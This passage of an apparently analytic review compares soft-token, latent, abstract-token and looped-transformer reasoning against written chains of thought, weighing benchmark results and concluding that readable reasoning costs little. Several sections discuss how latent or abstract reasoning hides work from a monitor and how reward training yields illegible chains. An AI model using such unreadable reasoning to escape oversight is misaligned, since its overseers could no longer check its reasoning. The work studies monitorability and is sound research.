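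Each cell in the table gives pass@1 (the accuracy of a single attempt), followed by pass@32 (the share of problems that at least one of 32 attempts solves). All the models reason in ordinary words at test time. OlympiadBench is a harder set of competition problems.

| Model and training set | Test | Untrained | Ordinary | Fuzzy | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, GSM8K | GSM8K | 71.4 / 96.8 | 75.9 / 94.1 | 76.7 / 97.4 | 77.2 / 97.9 |
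| Llama 3B, MATH | MATH-500 | 38.0 / 82.0 | 49.1 / 78.7 | 48.5 / 81.5 | 44.5 / 82.2 |
| Llama 3B, DeepScaleR | OlympiadBench | 17.9 / 52.3 | 23.2 / 50.8 | 19.5 / 54.4 | 21.0 / 53.3 |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | GSM8K | 82.6 / 98.5 | 81.2 / 95.1 | 83.7 / 98.2 | 82.6 / 98.3 |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | MATH-500 | 44.4 / 79.8 | 20.2 / 45.4 | 44.6 / 83.1 | 44.7 / 83.9 |
| Qwen 3B, MATH | MATH-500 | 29.0 / 81.0 | 59.0 / 83.6 | 58.1 / 84.4 | 54.7 / 84.4 |

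Butt and colleagues conclude that the three kinds of training are broadly equal at pass@1. This overstates the results for soft tokens, which score more than four points below ordinary training in both cases where the model was trained on MATH and tested on MATH-500. Fuzzy tokens come closer to ordinary training than soft tokens do.

Soft and fuzzy training usually beat ordinary training at pass@32, apparently because ordinary training lowers the score. It brought pass@32 below the untrained model's in every Llama row, while soft and fuzzy training mostly kept it level or raised it by a few points. Ordinary training made the Llama models much more certain of each next word, so their 32 attempts resembled one another. Soft and fuzzy training left that certainty near its original level. Fuzzy tokens involve almost no mixing of words, so the noise probably preserves the variety.

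The largest gap between soft and ordinary training was on MATH-500, after Llama 8B was trained on GSM8K. The model already solved 82.6% of GSM8K before this training. The gap arose because ordinary training cut its MATH-500 score by more than half, while soft training left the score unchanged.

Butt and colleagues also tested every trained model with ordinary, fuzzy and soft reasoning. Ordinary reasoning, in words, generally worked best, even for models trained on soft tokens. The Llama 3B model trained with soft tokens on MATH, for example, reached a pass@32 of 82.2% on MATH-500 when it reasoned in words and 80.2% when it used noisy soft tokens.

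A model that trains with soft tokens and then reasons in words is a language system, so its score counts toward L, the best score readable reasoning can achieve. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary reward training leaves language baselines short of what they could achieve (the shortfall a). It gives no evidence that words limit the finished model.

Even the training benefit may be smaller than it looks, because Butt and colleagues gave the ordinary models equal reward training but no method for preserving variety. Zheng and colleagues describe several such methods for training on ordinary words. One of them, SimKO, spreads the reward for a correct attempt over the most likely tokens at uncertain steps, instead of giving it all to the sampled token.

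### SofT-GRPO's case for soft reasoning

Zheng and colleagues make a stronger claim, that a model can do better if it keeps reasoning in soft tokens after training. They compared SofT-GRPO with GRPO, the standard reward-training method it modifies, on three models. Two of these are distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and already write long chains of thought. They trained all three on DeepScaleR and averaged the scores over five math benchmarks.

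| Base model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, SofT-GRPO | Pass@32, untrained | Pass@32, GRPO | Pass@32, SofT-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 61.3% | 61.4% | 83.2% | 82.4% | 85.2% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 32.6% | 32.8% | 56.3% | 55.3% | 57.1% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 73.7% | 73.7% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 90.2% |

The average gain is a negligible 0.13 points at pass@1. At pass@32 it is 2.19 points, but two of the five benchmarks have only 30 questions each and another has about 40. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, solving four more questions across those three benchmarks accounts for nine-tenths of the gain. Zheng and colleagues later ran this model 1,024 times on two of the benchmarks, and SofT-GRPO's lead over GRPO was statistically significant in two of the four comparisons. The lead also held when they varied GRPO's sampling temperature from 0.6 to 1.4, so it does not seem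 to come from sampling the GRPO model at too low a temperature.

As in Butt and colleagues' results, the lead is largest where GRPO has reduced variety. When the most common answer from 32 attempts was scored, the 1.5-billion-parameter model got 75.5% after SofT-GRPO and 70.9% after GRPO. Without any reward training, the same model got 75.4% reasoning in words. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference between the two methods to GRPO changing the probability of the one token it sampled, while SofT-GRPO changes several at once. GRPO reduced their 7-billion-parameter model's uncertainty about the next token almost to zero, but SofT-GRPO did not.

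Zheng and colleagues tested the SofT-GRPO models only with soft reasoning, so it is unclear whether the same models would do as well in words. Words worked better in Butt and colleagues' experiments, so this comparison is needed before the gain can count as an advantage of soft tokens at test time. Zheng and colleagues also report a 5.9-point lead over the earlier soft-token method on MATH-500 (47.2% against 41.3%), but the 41.3% comes from noisy soft reasoning. The corresponding model reached 44.7% when it reasoned in words.

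Training with SofT-GRPO took two to three times as long as training with GRPO. Its effect on the length of the reasoning varied greatly between models. The soft chains were 23% longer than the written ones on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 4% longer on the largest model, but on Llama they were about a seventh as long, averaging 712 tokens against 5,254.

The apparently large saving in the Llama result depends on an untuned written baseline. GRPO, with no reward for brevity, nearly doubled the length of Llama's reasoning. Butt and colleagues trained the same base model on the same problems but capped its written reasoning at 512 tokens.

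| Llama 3.2-3B trained on DeepScaleR | Reasoning length on MATH-500 | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written, GRPO (Zheng and colleagues) | 3,335 on average | 48.3% | 79.6% |
| Soft, SofT-GRPO | 633 on average | 47.2% | 77.6% |
| Written, capped (Butt and colleagues) | at most 512 | 48.1% | 79.6% |

The two papers used somewhat different training and sampling settings, but short written chains of thought are evidently enough for this model on these problems, and the shorter reasoning does not require soft tokens.

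### Soft tokens as a training aid

*Soft Teacher Forcing* (Google DeepMind, October 2026) uses soft tokens only to improve written reasoning, and involves no reward. In ordinary fine-tuning, a model learns to predict each word of a correct solution from the correct words before it, but at test time it must continue from its own words, which may be wrong.

Fahes and colleagues run the model once over the correct solution and record its predictions at each position. They then blend each correct token with the model's prediction for that position and train the model on the result. Suppose the correct token is "3" and the model gave 70% to "3", 20% to "4" and 10% to "2". With equal blending, the input becomes 85% "3", 10% "4" and 5% "2". The proportion varies at random during training, and the target is always the correct next token.

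| Gemma2-2B, fine-tuned on each set | GSM8K | MATH | MathQA | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 14.0% | 12.4% | 49.9% | 40.7% |
| Written chain | 44.7% | 14.4% | 59.9% | 38.2% |
| Coconut | 13.6% | 10.1% | 45.2% | 35.0% |
| Written chain, some words replaced by the model's own | 46.4% | 15.0% | 59.8% | 39.5% |
| Soft Teacher Forcing | 49.3% | 16.2% | 61.5% | 42.1% |

Accuracy on GSM8K also rose by at least two points for each of seven models from three families. Fahes and colleagues compared several ways of running the trained model, including soft reasoning, and found that reasoning in ordinary words worked best in most cases. The method adds one forward pass to each training step, which increases the arithmetic by roughly a third because a backward pass takes about twice as much as a forward pass.

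Scheduled sampling, an older technique that replaces some of the correct words with the model's own choices, gives more than a third of the GSM8K gain without any soft tokens. This supports the idea that the benefit comes from practice with imperfect input.

The 4.6-point gain on GSM8K shows how much results from plain fine-tuning can understate what written reasoning can do. The gain is larger than MUX's 4.0-point lead over a written chain on GPT-2, but the two results come from different models, so they do not prove that better training would erase that lead.

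### Agents that switch between text and vectors

The largest reported gains come from hybrids that write out some of their reasoning and keep the rest in vectors. *LaTER* (Li, 2026) reports 80.0% on the 2025 AIME, a 30-question competition exam, which is 10 points (three questions) higher than a standard written chain, with 33% fewer tokens. This difference would be evidence about the cost of reasoning in natural language only if the written model had received equivalent fine-tuning.

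*Hybrid Reasoning Agents* provides a closer comparison, using models built on Qwen3 at 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters that can run Python code and search the web. The model writes text until it produces a marker that switches it to latent mode. In this mode, a small added network converts each final hidden state into a vector close to a word embedding, which becomes the next input. Latent mode lasts 16 to 256 steps and ends when the vector's nearest embedding is that of an exit marker. The model writes its tool calls and final answers in text. It keeps its stored attention data between turns, so the vectors remain available after a tool returns a result.

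Training starts from 54,000 written solutions that include tool use. Other language models and the model's own certainty about each step determine which steps become latent. The added network learns to output the embedding of the word originally at each latent position. In a second pass, the model trains on its own converted vectors so that it adapts to the inputs it will receive in practice.

Reward training then uses 12,000 reasoning problems and 1,000 search problems. The reward applies only to choices the model made in text. The method records the vectors from each attempt and holds them fixed while it updates the model. The added network also stays frozen, so reward can influence the latent thoughts only indirectly, by changing the rest of the model. This is a weak test of whether reward training can produce reasoning that has no written form, because the latent steps begin as imitations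 of words and receive no direct reward.

The text agents used the same base models as the hybrid and the same data for both fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning that followed. Their reinforcement learning used either GRPO or ARPO, a variant designed for tool use. The hybrid also uses GRPO, so the GRPO text agent is its closest comparison.

| Test | 8B, GRPO | 8B, ARPO | 8B, hybrid | 14B, GRPO | 14B, ARPO | 14B, hybrid |
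|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 36.3% | 37.1% | 39.2% | 40.8% | 42.1% | 43.3% |
| AIME 2026 | 39.4% | 41.5% | 43.3% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 45.8% |
| MATH500 | 82.0% | 82.8% | 84.6% | 87.4% | 87.0% | 88.2% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 43.9% | 46.5% | 48.0% | 52.5% | 54.0% | 55.1% |
| MuSiQue (linked facts) | 27.5% | 28.5% | 32.0% | 32.0% | 31.5% | 34.5% |
| WebWalker (web search) | 30.0% | 32.0% | 42.5% | 38.5% | 40.5% | 49.5% |

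The hybrid scores highest in every comparison. On math, it leads GRPO by 0.8 to 3.9 points, but the paper reports an average margin of error of 3.8 points for the hybrid's math scores, so no single math result is decisive. The web-search lead is far too large to be due to chance. Before reward training, the hybrid and the text model scored almost the same on math (84.2% and 83.8% on MATH500 at 14 billion parameters), so most of the difference appears during reward training.

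The search results may reflect differences in tool use more than differences in the medium of thought, because the hybrid made valid tool calls more often than the GRPO agent, and its calls more often returned the answer. The details of the reward also matter. On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, the 8-billion-parameter hybrid scored 43.7% and ARPO scored 38.8%. When the researchers removed a small bonus for using both tools, the hybrid's score fell to 38.8%, the same as ARPO's.

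The paper reports a speedup of 2.1 times in its main text and a range of 1.8 to 2.6 times in its abstract. Since a latent step still needs a full pass through the model, nearly all the speedup must come from taking fewer steps. The paper reports 35% fewer total steps for the smallest model and up to 54% fewer for the largest.

Latent mode does not obviously explain that reduction, because the agent learned to use each latent step in place of one word. A separate measurement on 560 math problems fits this. At 14 billion parameters, the text agent averaged 497 tokens, while the hybrid averaged 284 tokens and 183 latent steps, for a total of 467, or only 6% fewer. At 8 billion parameters, the hybrid's total was 21% lower. The larger reductions elsewhere may come from more concise reasoning, which a text agent might also learn, but the paper includes no text agent trained to be brief.

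Its compute estimates have a similar problem. For the smallest model, the estimated arithmetic falls by 73%, but the reported number of steps falls by only 35%. These figures cannot both describe the same runs if every step takes about one full pass through the model.

A limit on length may also have favored the hybrid. On math, science and fact-linking questions, each system could take at most 4,096 steps, counting words and vectors together. The text agents averaged around 2,000 tokens, so some of their longer attempts probably hit the limit. Testing them with a larger limit would show how much of the accuracy gap comes from the limit.

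The most informative experiment replaces each latent vector with the embedding of the nearest word. This lowers MATH500 accuracy from 84.6% to 82.6% at 8 billion parameters and from 88.2% to 87.2% at 14 billion. Both scores are within a point of those of the GRPO text agents. The information in the vectors beyond a single word therefore adds one or two points on this test, and perhaps less, since the model never trained with the substituted words.

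## Invented tokens and shortened text

Unlike words, the vectors in the last section are continuous and unreadable. Abstract tokens are also unreadable, but they are discrete like words. If a model reasons better or faster in abstract tokens than in English, the gain must come from dropping the need to be readable, from keeping the chain short, or from the training, rather than from a vector holding more information than a word.

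### How a model learns to use meaningless symbols

The main test of this design comes from IBM. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, added 64 new tokens to the vocabularies of several open models and had the models reason only in those tokens before answering. Each new token can convey at most 6 bits, about a third of the maximum for a token from a normal vocabulary. The method allows at most 128 of these tokens per problem.

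The new abstract tokens start with random embeddings, so the model first goes through three rounds of warm-up, each with two phases. In the first phase, a training example consists of the question, followed by a written chain of thought, a run of abstract tokens and the answer. The abstract tokens can attend to the written chain but the answer cannot, so any information the answer gets from the written reasoning has to pass through the hidden states at the abstract positions. Training therefore pushes useful content into those states. In the first round, the abstract tokens are chosen at random, and a written step of 20 tokens gets between 1 and 10 of them. In later rounds, the model picks the abstract tokens itself after reading the written chain.

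The second phase removes the written chain. The model produces abstract tokens from the question alone, then trains on those tokens followed by the correct answer.

Reinforcement learning with GRPO follows the warm-up. The model samples several abstract chains and answers for each question, and another language model, gpt-oss-20b, rates the answers from 0 to 10. Unlike in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, the reward acts directly on the unreadable steps.

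The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers over a reference model's on everyday requests, and the HotpotQA score measures overlap with the correct answer. Token counts include both the reasoning and the answer.

| Training | MATH-500 score | AlpacaEval score | HotpotQA score | MATH-500 tokens | AlpacaEval tokens | HotpotQA tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
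| None | 82.4 | 52.4 | 51.1 | 1,205 | 322 | 527 |
| Pause tokens | 78.6 | 46.7 | 49.0 | 142 | 212 | 173 |
| Answers without chains | 85.8 | 54.9 | 51.3 | 394 | 298 | 331 |
| Stepwise internalization | 88.6 | 55.3 | 52.7 | 169 | 245 | 136 |
| Written chains | 89.8 | 57.0 | 54.8 | 1,522 | 460 | 679 |
| Written chains, then reward | 92.6 | 58.4 | 58.1 | 1,671 | 496 | 735 |
| Abstract, reward only | 82.0 | 50.4 | 49.0 | 118 | 229 | 149 |
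| Abstract, warm-up only | 88.0 | 55.9 | 53.7 | 173 | 251 | 174 |
| Abstract, warm-up, then reward | 90.8 | 60.8 | 58.8 | 144 | 225 | 171 |

The paper's headline figure of up to 11.6 times fewer tokens comes from MATH-500, where token use fell from 1,671 to 144. The factor is 4.3 on HotpotQA and 2.2 on AlpacaEval, where the answer itself takes up more of the text. Across the four models tested, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, the abstract version scored from 1.8 points lower to 0.6 points higher on MATH-500 than the best version with readable reasoning. With 500 questions, differences of that size could be due to chance. The abstract version scored 0.4 to 2.4 points higher on AlpacaEval and about the same on HotpotQA. So the experiment mainly shows that readable reasoning uses more tokens, and gives little sign that it lowers accuracy.

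### What the symbols contribute

Several ablations suggest that the symbols do more than give the model extra positions to compute in. Pause tokens also supply those positions, but they lowered every score. Accuracy rose as the vocabulary grew from one symbol to 64, then levelled off or fell slightly. The order of the symbols also matters, since shuffling the abstract tokens of the finished 8B model cut its MATH-500 score from 90.6% to 82.8%, close to the untrained model's score. Shuffling the steps of a written chain lowered the score by 11 points. The model also came to use a few symbols very often and most of them rarely, much as people use words, although this alone does not prove that the symbols stand for anything.

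Reward alone did not teach the model to use the symbols. When trained without the warm-up, it scored slightly below the untrained model on all three tests. As with Coconut and its successors, the useful content came from written chains of reasoning.

On hard problems, the method leaves most of the reasoning in English. On the 2025 AIME, the abstract version of Qwen3-8B scored 24.4% with 3,438 tokens, and the written version scored 25.6% with 9,343. At most 128 of those 3,438 tokens can be abstract, so the model wrote about 3,300 tokens of ordinary text after its abstract chain. The untrained model scored 23.3% with 3,981 tokens. The method worked much better on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the abstract version scored 50.5% with 174 tokens and the written version scored 51.5% with 1,382. Even on easier math, some of the working appears in the answer. For a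 triangle with sides 13, 14 and 15, the abstract version's answer refers to Heron's formula and includes the semi-perimeter, the area and the final division.

The written baselines were not trained to be brief. They learned from the long chains in a dataset made for reasoning models, and the rating model was instructed to look for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, but not brevity. The paper sets a length limit for the abstract chain and gives none for the written one. Its only short written chains are long ones cut off early. When the researchers stopped both kinds of chain after 64 tokens, the written version scored 84.8% on MATH-500 and the abstract one 87.1%. This doesn't show how well a model trained to write briefly would do, because a model trained to write over 1,600 tokens has barely restated the problem after 64.

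### Learning without written chains

*Learn Your Own Thoughts* trains a model without written reasoning chains, using a method called Abstract Token Curriculum. Despite the name, the thoughts are continuous vectors, so the method cannot separate the effect of readability from the effect of bandwidth. Unlike Coconut's curriculum, this one makes the problems harder in stages. In a graph task, the model first answers questions that need only a short path. Each new stage adds one link to the path and one continuous thought, and training checks only the final answer.

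On graphs of 40 nodes, a two-layer model trained from scratch in this way scored 99.9%. Coconut's best version, which learned from labels for the intermediate nodes, reached the same score but took 2.6 times as many passes through the data to get to 95%. A model that wrote out the path scored 63.5%. This baseline has the same weakness as in the earlier reachability experiments, and it also lacked the curriculum of growing difficulty.

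The researchers also tried sending corrections back through only the last five thoughts in a long sequence, which cut training memory to 27% and time per step to 63% of their previous levels. Accuracy fell to 51.0%, about the level of guessing, but reached 97.4% when training went back to earlier stages whenever the model began to fail them. These are small models on artificial tasks, but they learned multi-step latent reasoning with no text to imitate, which the reward-only version of Abstract-CoT failed to do.

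### Readable text made shorter

*Thinking Without Words* lacks a control, a model that has learned to reason briefly in English. Other researchers have built many such models, mostly to save money.

*CRISP* (2026) trains a model with a copy of itself as the teacher. The teacher's prompt includes an instruction to solve the problem concisely, while the student's contains only the problem. The student writes a solution, and training moves its probabilities for each token toward the teacher's. Every 50 steps, the student's weights replace the teacher's, so the target keeps getting shorter. The method doesn't require known correct answers.

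*ConPress* (2026) makes models write less by putting several questions in one prompt, and then trains them to be as brief on a single question. *ConMax* (2026) fine-tunes models on compressed versions of longer reasoning chains. In the table, CRISP's plain instruction is to be brief on every problem, while the cautious version adds a warning not to cut necessary steps from hard ones.

| Method | Model | Test | Fewer tokens | Change in accuracy |
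|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRISP, plain | Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 56.9% | none |
| CRISP, plain | Qwen3-14B | MATH-500 | 56.3% | +3.3 points |
| CRISP, plain | Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 28.4% | −11.6 points |
| CRISP, cautious | Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 17.5% | −4.6 points |
| ConPress | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | average of several | 48.7% | −0.6 points |
| ConMax | Qwen2.5-7B | average of several | 43% | −0.7 points |
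| ConMax | Qwen2.5-14B | average of several | about 30% | −1.5 points |

A model can therefore drop about half of its text on problems that are easy for it with almost no loss of accuracy, but cutting further lowers accuracy more. As CRISP's training with the cautious instruction continued, Qwen3-8B held its accuracy until its MATH-500 chains were about half their original length. By the time they were 2.4 times shorter, accuracy had fallen to about 93% on MATH-500 and from 76% to about 57% on AIME 2024. *ConPress* tested making a model skip its thinking altogether, which saved 72.5% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 7.7 points.

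Brief English may also be less useful to a monitor. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models growing portions of the chains from 12 reasoning models and measured how often the weaker models could then finish the problem. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12 and among the more concise, ranked second to last. Kimi-K2-Thinking, also one of the most accurate, ranked first, but its chains were long and repetitive. Overall, more accurate models wrote somewhat less helpful chains (a correlation of −0.39). The study did not require the models to write readable chains, so this correlation does not measure how such a requirement would affect accuracy.

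### Splitting the saving

*Thinking Without Words* and *CRISP* both tested Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, so their results can be used to estimate how much of the 11.6-fold reduction in tokens English could also achieve. CRISP's plain instruction shortened the chains by a factor of 2.3 without any loss. If it did the same for the written baseline in *Thinking Without Words*, the baseline would fall from 1,671 tokens to about 720, which is still 5.0 times the abstract version's 144. Cutting wordiness would then account for about 950 of the 1,527 tokens saved, leaving about 580.

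That estimate applies a ratio from one setting to another. CRISP ran the model in its "thinking mode", where it averaged 4,884 tokens, while Ramji and colleagues turned that mode off. Even CRISP's shortened chains averaged about 2,100 tokens, more than Ramji and colleagues' baseline, so that baseline may have less to cut. But CRISP doesn't reward correct answers, and a method that rewarded both accuracy and brevity might cut more.

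*Thinking Without Words* also contains two systems whose whole output is readable and short, and they allow a split within one experiment.

| Readable alternative | Tokens | MATH-500 | Saved in English | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRISP's ratio applied to the baseline | about 720 | 92.6%, if nothing is lost | 2.3× | 5.0× |
| Answers without chains | 394 | 85.8% | 4.2× | 2.7× |
| Stepwise internalization | 169 | 88.6% | 9.9× | 1.2× |

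Stepwise internalization, the iCoT method from the Coconut experiments, used only slightly more tokens than the abstract version and scored 2.2 points lower, but it received no reward training. Before reward training, the abstract version scored 88.0%, slightly below stepwise internalization. Reward training then added 2.8 points, the same gain as for the written chains. If it added as much to stepwise internalization, that model would reach 91.4% and the advantage of invented symbols on this test would disappear. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the two were also close before reward training (90.2% and 90.6%), although the abstract version led by about two points on the smaller models.

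A monitor would see little of the reasoning in a model trained by stepwise internalization, since it happens inside the forward passes. It would see even less in a chain of abstract tokens, where up to 128 passes in a row produce nothing readable. The comparison with the first row, where the reasoning is still written out, matters more for estimating the overhead of natural language. This benchmark supports an overhead factor of at most about five, and the true figure is probably lower, because nobody has yet given the short written chains the reward training that the abstract ones received.

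### Requiring one language

A few experiments provide a cross-check by restricting a model that already reasons in text. They change much less than the latent methods do, so any difference in results has fewer other explanations. But they can only detect the loss of habits the model has already formed, so they would miss anything a model might gain from being trained from the start without needing words.

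The best-known case comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). During reward training, DeepSeek's models began to mix English and Chinese in their reasoning, so the company added a reward for keeping to one language. It then trained a distilled 7-billion-parameter model with and without this reward. The reward kept the language consistent, while the mixing grew steadily worse without it. Math accuracy was comparable in the two versions, and coding accuracy was slightly lower with the reward. The result shows at most a small loss of performance, on one kind of task in one small model, though it is often cited as proof that readability reduces performance.

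Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, found a larger effect by blocking one language while the model writes. They used QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba. Given MATH500 problems in Chinese, it mixed languages in 77% of its answers, often because English was shorter or more exact. "Undefined", for example, is one token in English and two in Chinese. Blocking English lowered accuracy by 5.6 points. But it raised accuracy on fill-in questions from the Chinese college entrance exam, probably because the model had seen such questions mostly in Chinese.

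The 5.6 points are a poor estimate of how much performance a model loses when its reasoning must be readable. Anyone who knows both languages can read the mixed text, so the ban removes useful vocabulary without making the reasoning easier to understand. The ban is also imposed after training, so it disrupts the model's usual reasoning without giving it a chance to adapt. When the problems were in English, the model mixed languages in only 0.6% of its answers, so requiring it to reason in English would have changed almost nothing.

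In *Think Natively* (2025), removing a language-consistency reward from the paper's small multilingual model raised accuracy, but the model then answered every question in English. The reward had lowered accuracy because it required the model to use the user's language; the text was readable with or without it.

### Drift and illegible chains

Reward training can also make a model drift from ordinary English without switching to another language. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove that this drift has no upper limit when the reward depends only on the final answer, whereas fine-tuning on fixed examples does limit it. They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and conclude that developers cannot preserve readable reasoning at the frontier without losing performance.

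The second proof gives much weaker support to that conclusion than it seems to. Sullivan and Koller measure drift as the distance between what people would write and what the model writes, and they include the final answer. Suppose a model's chains match human ones perfectly, and that people get a question right 90% of the time. If the model is right with probability p, its drift is

0.9 × ln(0.9 / p) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / (1 − p)).

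This is 0.14 when the model is right 99% of the time and 0.60 at 99.99%, and it grows without bound as p approaches 1. The model drifts by making fewer mistakes than people do, while its reasoning stays as readable as before. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers. They reply that human-like chains would be wrong on problems people cannot solve, so a correct answer after such a chain would mean its words had changed meaning. But a chain can be correct and easy to follow even if few people would have thought of it. They also state that the theorem does not establish how much reward would be lost under a given limit in practice.

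According to Sullivan and Koller, an October 2025 study by Jose found that leading reasoning models sometimes write apparent nonsense, and that removing it considerably lowered accuracy. This suggested that the models were getting some use out of text that people cannot read.

Part of that result came from a faulty setup. Jose had run DeepSeek-R1 through an outside hosting company, and *r1 cot illegibility revisited* repeated the experiment with another host. Both runs used 100 GPQA-Diamond questions with the answer options removed, sampled three chains of thought per question, and had GPT-4o rate how illegible they were.

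| Host | Average illegibility | Rated 7 or more | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.3 | 20.3% | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Second | 2.3 | 0% | 40.5% | 28.8% |

With the second host, the nonsense disappeared and the answers improved. On the questions where the original chains had been least legible, the share of wrong answers fell from 78% to 48%. Jose replied that the criticism was convincing and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He added that a model might still get some use out of illegible text, even if legible text would work better. That would explain why removing the illegible passages hurt performance, but it would not show that the model performs worse when it has to be readable. Testing that requires measuring how well the same model does when it writes legibly from the start.

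*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes controlled experiments that trained distilled versions of R1 on math with different settings. Several runs, especially those that sampled tokens at a high temperature, ended with high accuracy but nonsensical tokens in the reasoning. A high temperature makes unlikely tokens more common whether or not they help, and rewarding the final answer does little to discourage the ones that do no harm.

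## Pretraining experiments with repeated layers

Most of the latent methods so far start from a model that has already learned to predict ordinary text. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suspect that this training stops such a model from searching in vectors. Pretraining a model with hidden steps would avoid the problem. The main design for doing so is the looped transformer.

### How the loop works

A looped transformer usually has three parts. Opening layers turn the tokens into hidden states, a block of layers processes those states r times with the same weights, and closing layers turn the result into a next-token prediction. Most designs also feed the output of the opening layers back into the block on every loop, so that each loop depends directly on the input text.

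The best-known example is Huginn, which Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. It has 3.5 billion parameters, with two opening layers, four repeated layers and two closing layers. At 32 loops, each token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The number of loops varied randomly during training, averaging 32, so that the model could later run at different depths. To save memory, training backpropagated through only the last eight loops.

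Two earlier attempts failed. In one, the hidden states of all the tokens became nearly identical. In the other, the model learned not to use the state carried over from the previous loop, and it predicted text no better with 32 loops than with one. Coconut models that don't use their latent thoughts on ProsQA have a similar problem.

Huginn can still write out a chain of thought. If a looped model beats an ordinary one while both write out their reasoning, the repeated layers have helped a model that still reasons in language. Testing whether repeated layers can replace written reasoning also requires varying how much the model writes.

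### Huginn with and without written steps

The table gives some of Geiping and colleagues' results. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, and in HellaSwag the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage. Pythia and OLMo are standard open models without repeated layers. The unlooped twin has the same design as Huginn but was trained with a single pass through the shared block.

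| Model | Training tokens | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | GSM8K, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 0.3 trillion | 34.6% | 66.7% | 3.3% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.5 trillion | 40.3% | 75.5% | 6.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4 trillion | 57.4% | 80.5% | 61.9% |
| Huginn, 32 loops | 0.8 trillion | 38.2% | 65.2% | 34.8% |
| Huginn, 1 loop | 0.8 trillion | 24.1% | 29.3% | 0.0% |
| Huginn, early version, 32 loops | 0.18 trillion | 29.2% | 48.8% | 9.0% |
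| Unlooped twin | 0.18 trillion | 27.0% | 37.3% | 1.8% |

Huginn comes close to the first OLMo-7B on general questions and far exceeds it at arithmetic, with half the parameters and a third of the training text. Its training text was weighted heavily toward code and mathematics, which could account for much of the arithmetic score. But Huginn also scored five times as high on GSM8K as its non-looped twin, which was trained on the same data, so the data doesn't explain that difference.

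The twin used far less computation than Huginn, though. About 1.5 billion of Huginn's parameters are in the shared block and another 1.5 billion are in layers that run once. At 32 loops, each token takes about as much computation as in an ordinary model with 1.5 + 32 × 1.5 = 49.5 billion parameters, or about 16 times as much as in the twin. Geiping and colleagues estimate that training Huginn took close to the computation needed for a 32-billion-parameter model, which is lower because most loops skip the backward pass. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests a 112-billion-parameter model as the fair comparison, but it multiplies all 3.5 billion parameters by 32, although only those in the shared block are repeated. Even by the lower estimate, the computation used to train Huginn could have trained a much larger ordinary model than any in the table.

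*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared Huginn's GSM8K accuracy with and without written reasoning steps. When told to return only the final answer and given examples in that form, Huginn scored 3.1% with 4 loops, 4.9% with 32 and 4.6% with 256. With written steps it scored 24.9%, or 38.1% under scoring that was lenient about the answer's format.

At 256 loops a token passes through 1,028 layers, far more than a three-step word problem should need, but Huginn apparently had not learned to use that depth for several calculations in a row. Lu and colleagues also examined the loops on 67 short problems that Huginn answered correctly, such as 2 × 3 + 1. The intermediate result, 6, and the answer, 7, became likely in the same early loops, whereas the 6 should become likely first if the model worked step by step.

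Loops help Huginn almost only when it also writes out its reasoning. Training can change this. The looped 3-billion-parameter model described earlier was trained specifically to replace written steps, and it nearly matched its written baseline on GSM8K.

Simply running a model for more loops is unlikely to have the same effect. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) reviews earlier work in which the benefit of extra loops levels off at about the average number used in training. Huginn's plateau at 32 loops fits that pattern.

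### Ouro and the models it matches

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduced Ouro, two models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters that run through their layers four times. They were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, nearly ten times as many as Huginn, and the paper reports that they match ordinary models of up to 12 billion parameters.

That comparison is based on stored parameters. As Gao and colleagues point out, four loops through 2.6 billion parameters take about as much computation as one pass through 10.4 billion. Ouro therefore needs less memory for weights than the largest models it is said to match, but nearly as much arithmetic per token.

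Gao and colleagues tested the reasoning versions of Ouro alongside two small ordinary models.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.6% | 35.0% | 90.6% | 69.1% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 49.2% | 35.4% | 91.6% | 73.0% |
| Ouro 1.4B, four loops | 50.8% | 44.2% | 92.2% | 72.4% |
| Ouro 2.6B, four loops | 62.5% | 51.7% | 92.2% | 82.7% |

Ouro 1.4B does as much arithmetic as a model with about 5.6 billion parameters. Gemma 4 E4B has roughly 4 billion parameters outside its embeddings. Ouro scores about the same as Gemma on three of the tests and 9 points higher on AIME 2025. The models differ in training data and fine-tuning, so the table cannot show how much of that lead comes from looping.

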